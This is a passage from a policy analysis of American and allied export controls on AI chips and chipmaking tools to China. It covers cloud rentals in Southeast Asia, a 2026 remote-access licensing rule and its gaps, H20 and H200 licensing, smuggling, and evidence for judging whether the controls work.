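Megaspeed's main business was legal. It put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American rules barred exports of advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

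As controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power Chinese firms use. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to that computing power. Neither Grunewald nor King has seen customer records, which the cloud companies keep private.

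A Commerce Department rule released on 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. It requires exporters of advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. One H100 counts as 16,000 units, so the limit is 750 H100s. Data-centre operators already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers must ask who the data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

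The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips used to train models for Chinese customers, so a foreign firm cannot do the training for them.

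The limit is low enough to stop large training runs. On the assumptions used above for the 32,000 chips, 750 H100s running for 90 days do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of outside estimates for training GPT-4. But the rule counts separate data centres together only if they are linked and share work, so a Chinese firm could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Those chips would be poorly suited to training one big model, but they would work well for answering customers' questions with a finished one.

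The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or video viewer sees next. An operator that rents out chips for this purpose cannot easily tell whether the customer is using them for something else, and inspectors would have the same problem.

The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The department now claims that renting computing power to Chinese firms has been illegal since 2023. A data-centre company that relied on the earlier advice would have a good argument in court.

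### What Washington licensed, and what allies made of it

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American limits on exports to China. Chinese firms bought almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the Commerce Department required a licence in April 2025. Smuggling grew while the requirement was in force, and the Financial Times estimated it at over $1 billion in three months. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the H20.

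The H200 is a much stronger chip. President Trump cleared it for sale in December 2025, and the Commerce Department wrote new export criteria in January 2026. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), officials may now consider a chip case by case if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Previously, they presumed they would refuse any chip with a total processing performance above 4,800. The conditions include a ban on military use, independent testing, and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

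In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. According to its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and officials had approved more than 879,000. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added over 40 per cent to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025.

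Very few of the approved chips have reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approval records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export control at the Commerce Department, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered the mainland, under 5 per cent of the number approved.

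Most of the refusals came from China, whose government approves H200 imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips the United States allows each buyer to purchase must stay outside the mainland. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of the Chinese debate, found widespread worry that buying H200s would make China's AI industry dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. The small number of deliveries is therefore weak evidence of how strict American controls are.

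Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the administration's quarrel over the H20 made American efforts look less credible to governments whose firms depend on Chinese customers. Allies also had reason to suspect that Washington bargains with its controls. In March 2026 officials were drafting, and then withdrew, a worldwide licensing rule that would have required countries to invest in American AI to get the largest chip orders. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, worried that the rule was meant as leverage over allies.

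The allies were more loyal than this suggests. South Korea and the European Union both added AI chips to their control lists in the autumn of 2026, after Washington had approved the H200 sales. They may have concluded that controls serve their own security whatever Washington does, or that they should have rules ready before Washington next reverses its policy. The Dutch complaint of a double standard was about the demand that ASML give up more sales. Europe has much less to lose from controls on AI chips, because it sells hardly any of them to China.

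### Two readings of the same evidence

On one reading, controls are extending the American lead at the frontier by years. China has bought hundreds of scanners and smuggled in hundreds of thousands of chips, yet Huawei still makes only a few per cent of what Nvidia does. Huawei lacks EUV machines, so its chips are weaker and its factories need twice as many wafers. The American advantage grows over time because each year of extra computing helps developers train better models and run more experiments.

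Another view is that controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in early 2023 that Chinese engineers would develop their own machines if they could not get ASML's. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market this year. Western toolmakers also lose Chinese revenue that funds their research. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong.

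Market shares are weaker evidence than they look, because Huawei's share rises if Beijing keeps H200s out, even if Huawei's factories make no more chips than before. China also wanted to replace foreign chips before the controls existed. It launched its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, four years before the first American restrictions on Huawei. Chinese industry observers told Global Times (*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, 2026) that substitution would continue whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and has reason to make the controls look futile, but if the observers are right, relaxing the controls would not win back the Chinese market.

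The two readings disagree less if one separates chips from the machines that make them. Selling H200s to Chinese firms takes customers from Huawei and so might slow it down. Selling scanners to SMIC takes customers from Chinese scanner makers but lets SMIC make more chips for Huawei. The argument that sales delay substitution is therefore a fair case for exporting some chips but a poor one for exporting scanners, at least until Chinese scanners work well.

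James Lewis of CEPA argues that chips a decade behind the best are good enough for modern weapons, and that China can already make such chips. He is probably right about most missiles and aircraft. But his argument doesn't apply to the narrower aim of keeping a lead in training the largest AI models, which takes far more computing power than a weapon does.

### Leaks that an agreement could close

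| Leak | Would a stricter agreement close it? |
|---|---|
| American licences for H20s and H200s | Yes, if it bound Washington |
| New scanner sales by allies | Yes |
| Servicing by allied toolmakers | Partly |
| Large rentals in third countries | Mostly, if the host countries took part |
| Smuggling | Partly |
| Scanners already in China | No |
| Chinese chip designs, tools and engineers | No |
| Published research and downloadable models | No |

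The effect of withdrawing servicing is the least certain. Some experts think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them, which would make a ban such as the MATCH Act's very powerful. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the field engineers are Chinese, hired locally, and would stay and work for someone else. Spare parts would be a bigger problem for China. Scanner lasers wear out, and China would have to rely on a domestic maker, Beijing RSLaser, or on unauthorised copies. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times thinks a Shanghai firm would take over the machines and dismantle some to learn from them.

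Smuggling would survive any agreement because resellers can charge one and a half to two times the normal price and break no Chinese law. But governments could make it much riskier. Malaysian and Chinese customs records differed by $3 billion for two years, and anyone comparing them monthly would have noticed. Location checks would catch a server that had left its licensed data centre, even if a labelled dummy in its place could fool a visitor. Malaysia and Thailand do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so an agreement among suppliers alone would leave out the countries the chips pass through.

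The factors in the bottom three rows limit what any form of agreement can do. Inspectors have no right to enter Chinese factories, and a treaty between the United States and the Netherlands would not remove scanners already in Shanghai. At best, a stricter agreement stops China's stock of scanners from growing and makes it harder to maintain.

### What would settle the argument

The rental rule will produce evidence soonest. If Chinese firms depended heavily on foreign data centres, the operators that stop serving them after February 2027 should have idle chips, and smuggled chips should become more expensive in China. If prices hardly move, either the customers did not need the rented chips much or they found other operators. Resale prices are useful evidence in general because journalists can collect them and a government cannot easily hide them.

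Chinese scanners will take longer to judge. Delivery to SMIC proves little, because a factory can accept a machine without using it. The useful figures are how many wafers the machines print a day and what share of the chips work. Engineers outside China can infer some of this by buying Chinese products and taking them apart, as they already do with Huawei's phones. Huawei's stacked chip, due in 2030, will test Epoch AI's forecast that the gap stays open through this decade.

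If Beijing allowed H200 imports freely, Chinese companies' purchases would also show whether Huawei's chips are a real substitute for Nvidia's. A rush to buy Nvidia's would mean that the companies had been using domestic chips because they had no choice, and that the controls had been hindering them.

Researchers need to compare types of equipment to find out whether controls cause substitution. If controls drove the shift to local suppliers, those suppliers should have gained the most share in tools that foreigners stopped selling, whereas if China's industrial policy drove it, they should have gained about equally in unrestricted tools. An overall share such as Bernstein's cannot separate the two causes, but sales since 2019 broken down by type of tool now could.
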